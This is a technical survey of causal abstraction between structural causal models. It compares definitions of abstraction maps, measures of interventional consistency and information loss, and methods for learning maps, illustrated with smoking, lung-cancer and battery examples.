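# Learning and measuring causal abstractions between structural causal models

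## Choosing what kind of map relates the two models

A causal abstraction is a map from a detailed causal model of a system to a coarser model of the same system that keeps the effects of interventions consistent. For example, a physicist can describe a heated gas by the motions of its molecules or by its temperature and pressure, and a political scientist can model an election voter by voter or district by district. The coarse model is useful only if intervening on its variables has the effects that the detailed model predicts. Much of the recent work on making this precise comes from Fabio Massimo Zennaro (University of Bergen, earlier Warwick), Theodoros Damoulas (Warwick), Joel Dyer (Oxford) and their co-authors. The work involves deciding what kind of map to accept as an abstraction, measuring how far a given map is from being consistent, and learning a good map when none is given. The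 choice of the kind of map comes first because it determines which maps can be measured or learned.

### Two models and the square between them

The models are structural causal models (SCMs), which Judea Pearl developed. An SCM has a set of variables that the modeller wants to describe, a set of unobserved noise variables, a probability distribution over the noise, and a function for each described variable that computes its value from its direct causes and the noise. The model's graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and most of this work assumes that the graph has no cycles. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x, which removes the arrows into X, and leaves every other function unchanged.

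Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, use a small example with two laboratories. Lab A models smoking, tar deposits in the lungs and lung cancer as a chain, each variable taking the value 0 or 1. In its model a fifth of people smoke; 80% of smokers and no non-smokers have tar; cancer follows in 40% of people with tar and 10% of people without it. Lab B has only smoking and health. Half of its people smoke, and the health variable equals 1 for 80% of smokers and 60% of non-smokers. The map from A to B sends smoking to smoking and cancer to health, keeps the values 0 and 1 as they are, and drops tar. (A health value of 1 presumably stands for bad health, since the map pairs it with cancer.)

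To check the map, picture a square. Lab A's smoking variable sits at the top left and its cancer variable at the top right; Lab B's smoking and health sit directly below them. The top edge is Lab A's experiment: set smoking, read off the distribution of cancer. The bottom edge is the same experiment in Lab B's model. The two vertical edges translate A's values into B's. There are then two routes from top left to bottom right, one that intervenes and then abstracts, and one that abstracts and then intervenes. Interventional consistency is the requirement that both routes give the same distribution, in which case the square "commutes". With μ for the top edge, ν for the bottom edge and α for the translations, the requirement reads

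α_health ∘ μ = ν ∘ α_smoking.

Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues (2023) point out in *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* that when every variable has finitely many values, each edge is a matrix of probabilities and the equation compares two matrix products.

The labs' square does not commute. Under do(smoking = 1), Lab A's model gives cancer with probability 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34, while Lab B's gives bad health with probability 0.8. Under do(smoking = 0), the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.60. Lab B could make the square commute by changing the probabilities in its table to 0.34 and 0.10. Definitions differ on whether the map counts as an abstraction without this change.

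### Four definitions

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) gave the original definition, called an exact transformation, in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. A map τ takes each joint outcome of all the low-level variables to a joint outcome of the high-level ones. For the labs, it turns a triple (smoking, tar, cancer) into a pair (smoking, health). An intervention map ω takes each low-level intervention from a chosen list to a high-level intervention. For every intervention i on the list, applying τ to the low-level distribution under do(i) must give exactly the high-level distribution under do(ω(i)).

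The map ω must be surjective, so that every listed high-level intervention corresponds to at least one intervention in the detailed model. It must also preserve order, meaning that if one intervention adds further settings to another, their high-level counterparts must stand in the same relation. In an example from Rubenstein and colleagues, two low-level variables always cancel, and a high-level variable represents their sum. Without the order condition, ω could pair doing nothing in the low-level model with setting the sum to 0 in the high-level model. The distributions would agree, but the high-level model would describe an intervention where nobody intervened.

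Whether Lab B may drop tar depends on the list of interventions. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that, in an acyclic model, dropping any variable that no listed intervention touches still gives an exact transformation. But Lab B cannot drop tar if the list includes do(tar = 0). In Lab A's model, this intervention leaves a fifth of people smoking and cancer at 10% for smokers and non-smokers alike, and no intervention on smoking or health reproduces that pattern, even after Lab B has corrected its health figures. If the list includes doing nothing, an exact transformation also requires the labs to agree on how many people smoke, which they do not.

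This also matters outside toy models. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but diet trials gave contradictory results because total cholesterol is the sum of two types with opposite effects. Two diets can raise the sum equally and move the risk in opposite directions, so no exact transformation leads from the model with both types to a model that uses only their sum.

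Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argued that exact transformations can match models artificially, and tightened the definition in steps. In their simplest example, two unrelated models each list only the empty intervention, and in each model one noise setting has probability 1. Each model then has a single possible state, so each is an exact transformation of the other under a τ that sends everything to the other model's state. To exclude such cases, they require that for every distribution over the low-level noise there is a high-level noise distribution that makes the match exact. They prove that this holds exactly when a map between the two models' noise settings agrees with τ under every listed intervention. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, describe a related defect that the noise map helps to remove. When several low-level outcomes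 are equally probable, τ can shuffle them and the distributions still match, although the shuffle has no causal meaning.

Choosing ω freely can also make causally different models count as transformations of each other. Suppose that X₂ copies X₁ in one model, and the two variables are independent in another. If the first model allows only interventions on X₁, and the second allows only interventions that set both variables to the same value, each model is a transformation of the other, with τ the identity, though only the first contains a causal link. Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from τ. They match a low-level intervention to a high-level one when τ maps the set of low-level states compatible with the first exactly onto the set of high-level states compatible with the second. Otherwise, the low-level intervention has no counterpart. They also require τ to be surjective, because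 otherwise the high-level model could contain an extra binary variable that has the same value in every state τ produces, and the model could behave arbitrarily when that variable takes its other value.

A map that meets these conditions is a τ-abstraction. In the labs example, the derived ω maps do(tar = 0) to the empty intervention, because people without tar can still have any combination of smoking and cancer. Consistency would then require that removing tar change nothing. This is false in Lab A's model, so the list of interventions must again exclude those on tar.

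Beckers and Halpern call an abstraction strong if every possible high-level intervention corresponds to some low-level intervention. A reasonable abstraction can fail this condition. For example, the high-level variables might be the numbers of black pixels in the upper half and in the left half of a picture. The halves overlap, so setting either count restricts the other. Beckers and Halpern's most restrictive notion, constructive abstraction, also requires the low-level variables to fall into separate clusters, one for each high-level variable, with perhaps one cluster left over. They expect it to be the most useful in practice.

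Eigil Rischel's 2020 master's thesis, *The Category Theory of Causal Models*, builds the clusters in from the start. An abstraction in Rischel's sense is a triple:

- a set R of relevant low-level variables;
- a surjective map a from R to the high-level variables;
- for each high-level variable, a surjective map α from the joint values of its low-level sources to its own values.

For the labs, R contains smoking and cancer, a maps them to smoking and health, and the α maps are identities. Consistency is checked separately and is not part of the triple, so the labs' map is an abstraction under this definition, although an inconsistent one. Zennaro's group mostly uses this definition.

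Jun Otsuka and Hayato Saigo (2022) require a graph homomorphism between the models' graphs, which maps nodes to nodes and arrows to arrows without reversing any arrow. Each model assigns value sets to the nodes of its graph and probability tables to the arrows. The two assignments are linked by a natural transformation, a concept from category theory. It is a family of translations between value sets for which following an arrow and then translating gives the same result as translating and then following the corresponding arrow. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) also uses a natural transformation but maps the graphs in the opposite direction, from high-level to low-level, so there can be low-level variables that no high-level variable maps to. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) brings the notion of a strong abstraction into the category-theoretic setting and,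 except for counterfactuals, assumes little about the models beyond having no fundamentally hidden variables.

### What each requirement permits and forbids

Zennaro (2022), in *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models*, compares these definitions by separating two layers of a map. The structural layer maps the variables, and possibly the arrows, of one graph to those of the other. The distributional layer maps the variables' values, and through them their probabilities. Coarsening can happen at either layer. Merging smoking and tar into one variable is structural coarsening, while reducing a three-point smoking scale to yes or no is distributional coarsening.

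Functionality means that the map covers everything on the low-level side. For variables, this rules out dropping tar, though a modeller can still merge tar with smoking. Otsuka and Saigo's definition implies functionality on variables, while Rischel's uses the set R to avoid requiring it. Every definition in the review requires functionality on values, because the probability of each low-level value must be assigned to some high-level value. If the map covers grades 1 and 2 of a smoking scale but not grade 0, the non-smokers' share of the probability is lost and the rest must be rescaled.

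Surjectivity means that every high-level element has at least one low-level element mapped to it. For variables, Lab B cannot add an environmental factor that affects both smoking and cancer if Lab A has no such variable. One might want to allow the addition, since a factor that Lab A treated as noise may be worth modelling as a variable. For values, every grade on the high-level smoking scale must have a low-level value that maps to it.

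An injective map cannot merge variables or values. Merging them is usually the purpose of abstraction, so it is unsurprising that no definition requires injectivity.

Functoriality requires the map to preserve every causal link and its direction, so the path from smoking through tar to cancer becomes an arrow from smoking to cancer. A high-level model in which cancer causes smoking violates this requirement. So does one that omits a weak link, though Zennaro notes that some modellers will want that simplification. Only Otsuka and Saigo require functoriality. Nobody requires its stronger variants, fullness (the high-level model adds no arrows, such as a direct effect of smoking alongside the one through tar) and faithfulness (no two arrows collapse into one).

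| Requirement | Rubenstein and colleagues | Beckers and Halpern (τ-abstraction) | Rischel | Otsuka and Saigo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every low-level variable has a target | not stated | not stated | no | yes |
| Every high-level variable has a source | no | not stated | yes | no |
| Arrows keep their direction | not stated | not stated | no | yes |
| Every low-level value has a target | yes | yes | yes | yes |
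| Every high-level value has a source | no | yes | yes | no |

The entries read "not stated" because a single map on joint outcomes has no explicit structural layer on which to impose conditions. Such a map also lets one low-level variable contribute to several high-level ones. In an example from Beckers and Halpern, an object's mass contributes to both its kinetic and its potential energy, but Rischel's map a would have to assign mass to one or the other.

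Zennaro does not argue for any particular selection of properties, and leaves consistency for later work. Omitting consistency limits what one can conclude from the comparison, because none of these properties constrains the high-level functions. Lab B's wrong health figures therefore satisfy all of Rischel's conditions. Consistency can also constrain the graph indirectly, since few graphs can match the distributions under many interventions, though Zennaro does not say how few.

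### From clustered graphs to partial maps

Schooltink and Zennaro (2024), in *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions*, answer this question for an important special case by comparing Rischel's definition with Cluster DAGs (directed acyclic graphs), which Anand and colleagues introduced in 2023. A Cluster DAG sorts all the variables into clusters and has an arrow from one cluster to another whenever a variable in the first directly causes a variable in the second. A two-headed arrow marks a hidden common cause, and the graph must have no cycles. The construction doesn't use values or probabilities.

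Their main result concerns maps that use every low-level variable and translate values one to one. If such a map is consistent, the high-level graph must be the Cluster DAG of the low-level graph. Conversely, every Cluster DAG has a consistent map of this kind. The modeller's choice of clusters therefore determines the arrows. The proof assumes faithfulness, which here, unlike above, means that variables are statistically independent only where the graph implies it.

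The one-to-one condition is restrictive because it lets a modeller group variables but not merge distinct values. Schooltink and Zennaro show that the result fails without it. Let Y be the product of X, which is 1 or 2, and Z, which is always odd. If the high-level model records only whether Y is even, Z has no effect on the recorded value. The map is consistent, but the Cluster DAG still has an arrow from Z to Y.

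The other condition, that every variable belongs to a cluster, rules out dropping tar. Suppose smoking and air pollution both cause tar, and tar causes both lung cancer and shortness of breath. If tar is clustered with one of its causes, it is no longer possible to intervene on the two causes separately. If it is clustered with one of its effects, that effect becomes a cause of the other. Schooltink and Zennaro therefore define Partial Cluster DAGs, which may omit variables. Without tar, each cause gets an arrow to each effect, and a two-headed arrow joins the effects because tar was their common cause. The correspondence with consistent one-to-one maps also holds for Partial Cluster DAGs.

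The same paper shows that Rischel's abstractions are equivalent to Beckers and Halpern's constructive τ-abstractions, provided that every combination of low-level values arises from some setting of the noise. In Lab A's model, non-smokers never have tar, so this condition holds only if the noise includes a setting, of probability zero, in which a non-smoker has tar.

Schooltink and Zennaro (2026), in *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings*, relax surjectivity on variables, so that a detailed model can describe just one part of a coarse model. Several detailed models can then map into the same coarse one. In their example, a coarse model of a forest has humans, predators, deer and squirrels. One detailed model covers hunting, deer, squirrels and berry bushes, and another covers wolves, eagles, red deer, fallow deer and squirrels. The second model's map adds wolves and eagles to get predators, and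 adds the two deer species to get deer. Relaxing surjectivity alone would allow too many maps, so the definition also requires that the coarse graph, restricted to the variables that the map uses, be a Cluster DAG of the detailed one.

This lets researchers pool data recorded at different resolutions. In a simulation with 2,000 samples from the first model and 4,000 from the second, Schooltink and Zennaro estimated the joint distribution of deer and squirrels. The error, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence (zero for a perfect estimate), was 0.34 and 0.77 for the separate datasets and 0.22 for the merged one. Merging also yields an estimate of how predators and humans vary together, which neither dataset records, but that estimate depends on the method used to fill in the missing values. Even when the embeddings are consistent, several coarse models with different distributions can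 sometimes fit the same detailed models. Schooltink and Zennaro conjecture that the distribution is unique if at least one embedding constrains every causal arrow and every hidden common cause.

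## Measuring how far a map is from consistent

The two labs' map satisfies Rischel's definition no matter what figures Lab B puts in its health table. To tell how bad the map is, or whether another would be better, a modeller needs a number. Zennaro's group calculates one by comparing the two routes around the square.

### The error of the two labs' map

The interventional consistency (IC) error is the distance between the distributions that the two routes give. For a cause X and an effect Y,

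E_IC = D(α_Y ∘ μ, ν ∘ α_X).

D is the Jensen-Shannon distance. To compute it for two distributions p and q, take their average m = (p + q)/2 and then

D(p, q) = √(½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)),

where KL(p‖m) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum of p(x) log(p(x)/m(x)) over all values x. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, give an intuitive reading. Someone tosses a fair coin, draws a value from p or from q depending on the result, and shows only the value. The quantity under the root is the information that the value carries about the coin. It is zero when p and q are equal. With natural logarithms the distance can't exceed √(ln 2), about 0.833, which it reaches when p and q have no value in common.

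For the labs, write each distribution as (probability of 0, probability of 1):

| Intervention | Lab A's route | Lab B's route | Average | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| do(smoking = 0) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.65, 0.35) | 0.385 |
| do(smoking = 1) | (0.66, 0.34) | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.43, 0.57) | 0.336 |

In the first row, the two divergences from the average are 0.168 and 0.129. Half their sum is 0.148, and the square root of that gives a distance of 0.385. *Abstraction Between Structural Causal Models and Measure of Abstraction Error* (Zennaro, 2023) defines the error for a cause and an effect as the largest distance over the low-level values of the cause, so the labs' error is 0.385.

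A larger model has many cause-and-effect pairs, and the modeller chooses which ones to check. These pairs form the assessment set, and the overall error is the supremum (here the largest value) of their errors. The labs' set contains only one pair, smoking and health, so the overall error is also 0.385.

### A model that says nothing scores zero

Zennaro and colleagues point out that Lab A could get a perfect IC error by mapping everything to a model with one variable that has one value. Both routes would then end at that value with probability 1, so the model would be consistent but useless.

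Detecting this requires mapping from the high-level model back to the low-level one and checking what is preserved. Because α usually maps several low-level values to one high-level value, it has no ordinary inverse. Zennaro and colleagues use the Moore-Penrose pseudo-inverse, α⁺ = αᵀ(ααᵀ)⁻¹, which for these maps spreads probability evenly over the low-level values that share a high-level value. If a map merges smoking grades 1 and 2 into "smoker", α⁺ sends "smoker" back to each grade with probability ½. Applying α⁺ and then α recovers the original high-level distribution, since α ∘ α⁺ is the identity, but applying α first loses the difference between the grades.

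With arrows available in both vertical directions, there are four ways to compare two routes:

| Measure | Distance between | And | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional consistency (IC) | α_Y ∘ μ | ν ∘ α_X | Lab B's results go to a decision rule that was tuned on Lab A's coarsened results |
| Interventional information loss (IIL) | μ | α_Y⁺ ∘ ν ∘ α_X | Lab A replaces an expensive step of its own model with Lab B's model, then continues in full detail |
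| Interventional superresolution information loss (ISIL) | ν | α_Y ∘ μ ∘ α_X⁺ | a lab with a coarse model wants a detailed model to reproduce its predictions |
| Interventional superresolution consistency (ISC) | α_Y⁺ ∘ ν | μ ∘ α_X⁺ | detailed results go to a decision rule that was tuned on refined predictions from the coarse model |

The one-value model no longer scores zero under IIL. α⁺ maps its single value to a cancer probability of ½ under every intervention. The distance between (0.5, 0.5) and Lab A's distribution is 0.319 for non-smokers and 0.115 for smokers, so the IIL is the larger of these, 0.319. Lab B's IIL is higher, at 0.385, the same as its score on the other three measures because its value maps are identities. Lab B's figures are so far off that a coin toss predicts cancer better. If Lab B corrected them, its IIL would fall to zero, below that of the one-value model.

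ISIL is the least strict of the four measures. Suppose that setting smoking to grade 1 gives a cancer risk of 20%, setting it to grade 2 gives 40%, and the high-level model gives smokers a risk of 30%. The ISIL error is zero because ISIL averages the risks for the two grades, which gives 30%. The IC error is 0.082 because neither grade has a risk of 30%, and no other high-level risk would bring it to zero. This is the same problem as in the cholesterol example, and *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) describes it for any map that merges interventions with different effects.

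### How the errors behave

For any given map, IIL is at least as large as both IC and ISC, and each of those is at least as large as ISIL. This is because processing two distributions in the same way cannot move them further apart. For example, applying α_Y to both distributions in the IIL row of the table gives the two in the IC row, so IC cannot be larger than IIL. However, the map with the lowest IIL does not necessarily have the lowest IC.

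When one map takes a detailed model to an intermediate one and a second takes that to a coarse one, the error of the combined map is at most the sum of the two errors. A modeller can therefore test the detailed model against reality once, then bound the error of each simplification without new experiments. The combined error can even be smaller than that of the first step, since the second map can undo the first map's error. Other ways of comparing distributions, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, lack this additive bound. In an example from Rischel and Weichwald, two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. Removing the influence of the second from the model gives a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.22, and then removing the influence of the first gives 0.39, yet the divergence between the first and last models is 1.52. With both machines at their top setting, the original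 model gives a temperature above 1 in 39% of cases and the final model in 0.01%. The Jensen-Shannon distances for the two steps are 0.2 and 0.22, and the distance between the first and last models is 0.37, which is less than their sum.

Within a single model, however, zero error on each step of a causal chain does not imply zero error on the whole chain. Suppose half of the people smoke, smokers always have tar and non-smokers never do, and the risk of cancer is 10%, plus 20 points for tar and 40 points for smoking itself. A high-level model with the same three variables, but no direct arrow from smoking to cancer, can exactly match the effect of smoking on tar and the effect of tar on cancer. The latter is 30% under do(tar = 0) and 50% under do(tar = 1), averaged over smokers and non-smokers. But the high-level model predicts a cancer risk of 30% under do(smoking = 0), where the detailed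 model gives 10%, and 50% under do(smoking = 1), where the detailed model gives 70%. Likewise, zero error when intervening on each of two causes separately does not imply zero error when intervening on both together.

So a modeller can't check a few links and infer the rest. Zennaro and colleagues estimate that n high-level variables give about 2²ⁿ pairs of cause and effect sets to check, or about a million for ten variables. That estimate counts every pair of sets, but the two sets must be non-empty and must not overlap. The exact number is therefore 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1, which is 57,002 for ten variables and still grows exponentially. Before checking the pairs, the modeller tests whether the map reverses the causal order of any two variables. If it does, the arrows no longer form routes that can be compared, and Zennaro and colleagues set the error to infinity. The time this test takes grows only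 with the number of arrows in the graph.

### Choosing the assessment set

The complete assessment set contains every pair of non-empty, non-overlapping sets of high-level variables. It excludes the case of no intervention, but the difference in smoking rates still matters (a fifth of people smoke in Lab A's model and half in Lab B's), because the set includes the pair with health as the cause and smoking as the effect. Setting health doesn't affect smoking, so this pair just compares the shares of smokers, and the distance is 0.225. Even after Lab B corrected its health figures, its error over the complete set would be 0.225.

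A causal assessment set drops such pairs by requiring that each effect lie downstream of some variable in the cause set. The shares of people can still affect the comparison indirectly. For example, if environment and genetic factors both cause cancer, the effect of environment alone depends on how common each genetic type is. A parental assessment set avoids this by pairing each effect with all of its direct causes, so it compares only the mechanisms. It also has at most n pairs. A modeller who cares about particular interventions can list only those in a custom set.

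### Two experiments on a lung-cancer model

Zennaro and colleagues tested how much these choices matter on LUCAS, a twelve-variable toy model of lung cancer. In both experiments the variables were already matched, and they searched every possible value map and picked the one with the lowest error.

In the first, smoking maps to smoking, and coughing and fatigue together map to health. Lab B had three candidate tables for the effect of smoking on health. Minimising IC and minimising IIL led to different tables and maps, with errors of 0.029 and 0.160 respectively. The IC map sends two of the four combinations of coughing and fatigue to each health value, while the IIL map sends three to one value and one to the other. Zennaro and colleagues then tried both maps on two tasks, producing the same health index in both models and predicting car accidents in Lab A's model using coughing and fatigue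 from Lab B's model.

| Estimated probability | do(smoking = 0) | do(smoking = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Health index is 1, IC map: Lab A, Lab B | 0.607, 0.600 | 0.797, 0.797 |
| Health index is 1, IIL map: Lab A, Lab B | 0.413, 0.498 | 0.681, 0.799 |
| Car accident, Lab A's model alone | 0.679 | 0.766 |
| Car accident, through the IC map | 0.256 | 0.341 |
| Car accident, through the IIL map | 0.427 | 0.680 |

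Each map does better than the other at the task its measure describes. Both predict accidents poorly, though. The IIL map is the better of the two, but its prediction for non-smokers is 25 points too low.

The second experiment varied the assessment set. In Lab C's coarse model, a three-valued environment variable and genetic factors cause lung cancer. Anxiety and peer pressure map to environment, and genetics and allergy map to genetic factors. Lab A's model was meant to reproduce Lab C's cancer predictions under interventions on environment, so the search minimised ISIL.

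| Estimated probability of cancer | Environment = 0 | Environment = 1 | Environment = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab C's model | 0.445 | 0.555 | 0.655 |
| Lab A, map from the causal set | 0.194 | 0.271 | 0.438 |
| Lab A, map from the parental set | 0.563 | 0.730 | 0.807 |
| Lab A, map from the custom set | 0.557 | 0.730 | 0.806 |

The custom set contained only the effect of environment on cancer. It led to the same map as the parental set, so the small differences between the last two rows are sampling noise. The search took about 8 seconds with the custom set and 24 with the causal one. Zennaro and colleagues explain the causal set's worse result as a compromise among many interventions, but its map also swaps the two values of lung cancer, so that a patient with cancer counts as one without it, and reverses the order of the environments. That is why its 0.194 is exactly 1 − 0.806. The error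 does not penalise a map for exchanging sick and healthy people if that gives a better fit.

### Worst case or average

Using the largest error as the score bounds the error of every intervention in the assessment set, but it also lets a single unusual intervention determine the score. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) gives the example of setting a room to 70°F. One unrealistic low-level way to do this is to superheat one corner and freeze the rest so that the temperature averages 70°F.

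Beckers and colleagues address this with an intervention distribution, which gives the probability that each low-level intervention is the one that carries out a given high-level intervention. The error for a high-level intervention is then the expected distance over the low-level interventions that carry it out, and the worst case is now taken only across high-level interventions. They also define a version for users who can tolerate small errors but not large ones, which gives the probability that the error exceeds a chosen threshold.

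Rischel and Weichwald likewise ask the modeller to say how high-level interventions happen in practice, but they average the outcomes before measuring the distance. If smokers are equally likely to be at grade 1 or grade 2 in the earlier example, averaging the outcomes first gives an error of zero, while averaging the two distances gives 0.078. The first figure suits a health ministry that wants the total number of cases, and the second suits a doctor whose patient smokes at one grade or the other. ISIL is the special case of Rischel and Weichwald's approach in which every low-level option is equally likely, an assumption that Zennaro and colleagues concede may be physically meaningless.

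The two approaches also differ in how they define distance. Beckers and colleagues start from a distance between individual states and let researchers weight the variables they care about. Rischel and Weichwald object that this means deciding how important the high-level variables are before knowing whether those variables are any good. They add that someone who knows what the model is for can simply test it on that task.

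An average is the better choice when modellers know how people will intervene and expect that to stay the same. For example, total cholesterol is a usable variable if doctors only prescribe a few diets with similar effects on its two components. The worst case is safer when anyone may choose any diet, or when nobody knows which they will choose. An average leaves out any failure that occurs only under interventions with zero weight. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) averages over a distribution of interventions, so zero error there implies a match only with probability 1 under that distribution.

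### What a low error does not guarantee

All of these measures take the modeller's choice of variables as given. Once Lab B corrects its health figures, its IC error over smoking and health is zero, although its model still can't reproduce the effect of removing tar. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested more than thirty metrics on ten systems, using agreed high-level explanations and deliberately broken versions of them. Only causal metrics reliably told valid explanations from broken ones, and only when they also intervened on the variables that the explanation leaves out. Their own metric, the Causal Abstraction Error, does this and passed every test.

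Zero error also does not guarantee that a good decision in one model is a good decision in the other. Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several actions and learns from the rewards. In their setting, the actions are interventions on an SCM and the reward is one of its variables. Even when the IC error is zero, the abstraction map may not take the best action in the low-level model to the best action in the high-level model.

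A map with zero error can still change which action is best. One example is the swap seen in the LUCAS experiment. Suppose that in both models, 80% of patients are cured with treatment and 20% without it. A map that swaps treated with untreated and cured with uncured has zero error, but it turns the best action into the worst. Requiring the map to preserve the order of rewards rules out this swap, but the best action can still change. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The first is better on average. If the high-level model records the reward of 0.5 as 0.1 and leaves the others unchanged, the rewards stay in order and the error is still zero, but the second action is now better on average.

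To control this, Zennaro and colleagues replace the Jensen-Shannon distance with the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the reward values are. They also add the reward discrepancy, which measures how far the map shifts the rewards. The expected rewards of an action and its high-level counterpart differ by at most the sum of the IC error and the reward discrepancy. In the last example, the IC error is 0 and the discrepancy is 0.4, which equals the drop from 0.5 to 0.1. If every high-level action has a low-level source, the transferred action therefore falls short of the best one by at most twice that sum. When the sum is too large for this bound to be useful, the low-level results can still reduce the exploration needed. Zennaro and colleagues analyse an algorithm that transfers the estimated rewards and upper bounds on them instead of the choice of action.

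## Learning the map from known models or from data

Every error measure so far scores a map that somebody has already proposed. To learn a map, a modeller searches for the one with the lowest score, and the difficulty of the search depends on what the modeller knows beforehand. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2022), in *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models*, list the possible starting points. A modeller who has both models and the full map only needs to measure the error. Taking knowledge away step by step gives five learning problems:

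- **Completion:** the modeller has both models and knows which variables correspond, but not which values correspond.
- **Abstraction design:** the modeller has both models, but must also work out which variables correspond.
- **Mechanism design:** the high-level model has variables and possible values, but no probabilities yet.
- **Granularity design:** the modeller knows the high-level variables, but not how many values each should have.
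- **Abstracted model design:** the modeller has only the low-level model.

When the high-level probabilities or values can also be chosen, minimising the abstraction error alone can produce a useless model, such as the one-value model, whose error is always zero. Zennaro and colleagues therefore propose minimising e + λi, where e is the abstraction error, i is the information loss and λ is a weight that the modeller sets. Here the information loss compares the low-level model's distribution without interventions to the distribution obtained by mapping the high-level model back to the low level. In their example, the low-level model contains environmental stress, smoking and cancer, and 24% of people smoke.

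| High-level model and map | Error e | Information loss i |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking and cancer, 80% smokers, values kept | 0 | 0.44 |
| The same model, values of both variables swapped | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Smoking and cancer, 20% smokers, values kept | 0 | 0.24 |
| One variable with one value | 0 | 0.37 |

The one-value model scores worse than the model with 20% smokers but better than the one with 80%. If the model with 80% smokers is the only candidate, any λ above about 1.7 gives the swapped map the better score, even though that map turns smokers into non-smokers and is inconsistent.

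Later methods start from different kinds of knowledge. Zennaro and colleagues (2023) addressed the completion problem by learning all the value maps jointly. Felekis, Zennaro and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions*, used samples instead of known models. Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-Based Simulators*, fixed the map on outcomes and learned the high-level model, a combination missing from the 2022 list. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* allows the noise distributions to differ from those that generated the training data.

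| Method | Given | Learned | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint method (Zennaro and colleagues) | both models, matching of variables | value maps α | finitely many values |
| COTA (Felekis and colleagues) | both graphs, intervention map ω, samples with and without interventions | one map τ on joint outcomes, possibly random | no hidden common causes |
| Surrogates (Dyer and colleagues) | a simulator, τ, a family of candidate surrogates | the surrogate and ω | surrogates with a likelihood that a computer can evaluate and differentiate |
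| *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* | ω, samples from one population per model | a linear τ | additive, independent noise |

### Both models known

If the variables take finitely many values, the modeller could in principle try every map. In one test case, environment and smoking, both binary, merge into a single binary variable. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to map their four joint values to two high-level values. Two of these use only one high-level value, so 14 are surjective. Tar and cancer stay binary and have two possible maps each, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 combinations. A computer can check these almost instantly, but a small model of battery manufacturing, described below, has about 1.6 × 10²⁰ combinations.

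The joint method replaces this search with gradient descent:

1. **Relax the maps.** Each value map is a matrix with a column for each low-level value, a row for each high-level value and a single 1 in every column. The method temporarily allows any entries between 0 and 1, so that it can improve a map by small changes.
2. **Push the entries towards 0 and 1.** The method stores an unrestricted weight W for each entry and converts each column with a softmax, e^(W_ij/T) / Σ_k e^(W_kj/T). Lowering the temperature T sharpens the result. Weights of 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.55 and 0.45 at T = 1, but 0.88 and 0.12 at T = 0.1.
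3. **Penalise unused values.** For each row, the method adds 1 minus the row's largest entry. This penalty is zero when every high-level value has a low-level value that maps fully to it.
4. **Combine the terms.** The loss is λ times the largest Jensen-Shannon distance over the assessment set, plus the penalty. (This λ is unrelated to the one above.)
5. **Descend.** The method starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the loss. Since it can get stuck in a local optimum, Zennaro and colleagues run it from several starting points and keep the best result.

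A single value map usually appears in several squares. The map for smoking, for example, affects the errors for both tar and cancer. Zennaro and colleagues compared their method, which learns the maps jointly, with two simpler ones. The independent approach solves each square separately and then combines the conflicting answers. The sequential approach solves one square at a time and keeps each map fixed once learned. In four lung-cancer scenarios small enough to check every map, the average distance from the best map was 0.85 for the joint method, 1.45 for the sequential and 3.25 for the independent. The distance is the sum of absolute differences between matrix entries. The spreads are large (0.64, 1.55 and 2.06), so the advantage over the sequential approach is uncertain.

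Removing the surjectivity penalty in one scenario lowered the summed Jensen-Shannon distances from 0.72 to 0.68 but raised the distance from the best map from 3.0 to 5.0. Each wrongly assigned value adds 2 to that distance, so wrong assignments rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 out of eight. Without the penalty, the method improved the fit by mapping nothing to a high-level value. Even with the penalty, the method did not reach the optimum in this scenario. Two of the three squares had an average error of 0.28, although the best map has a worst-case error of about 0.21.

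The battery experiment uses data from two laboratories that coat electrodes, one in France and one in Warwick. Both set the gap of the coating machine and record the mass of the dried coating, which determines the battery's energy density. The French data have 64 samples at three gaps, while the Warwick data have 239 at six gaps, with the mass measured at two places. Zennaro and colleagues estimated the probabilities in both models from the observed frequencies, sorted the masses into five bins and learned a map from the Warwick model to the French one. They then held out one gap at a time and predicted the mass bin with a linear regression.

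| Training data | Test data | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| French, other gaps | French, held-out gap | 1.86 ± 1.75 |
| French, other gaps, plus all transferred Warwick data | French, held-out gap | 0.22 ± 0.26 |
| French and transferred Warwick, other gaps | French and transferred Warwick, held-out gap | 1.22 ± 0.95 |

In the first two rows, transferred data reduce the typical error from about 1.4 bins to 0.5. The third row uses a different test set, so its 1.22 is not evidence that transferred data help when they leave out the held-out gap.

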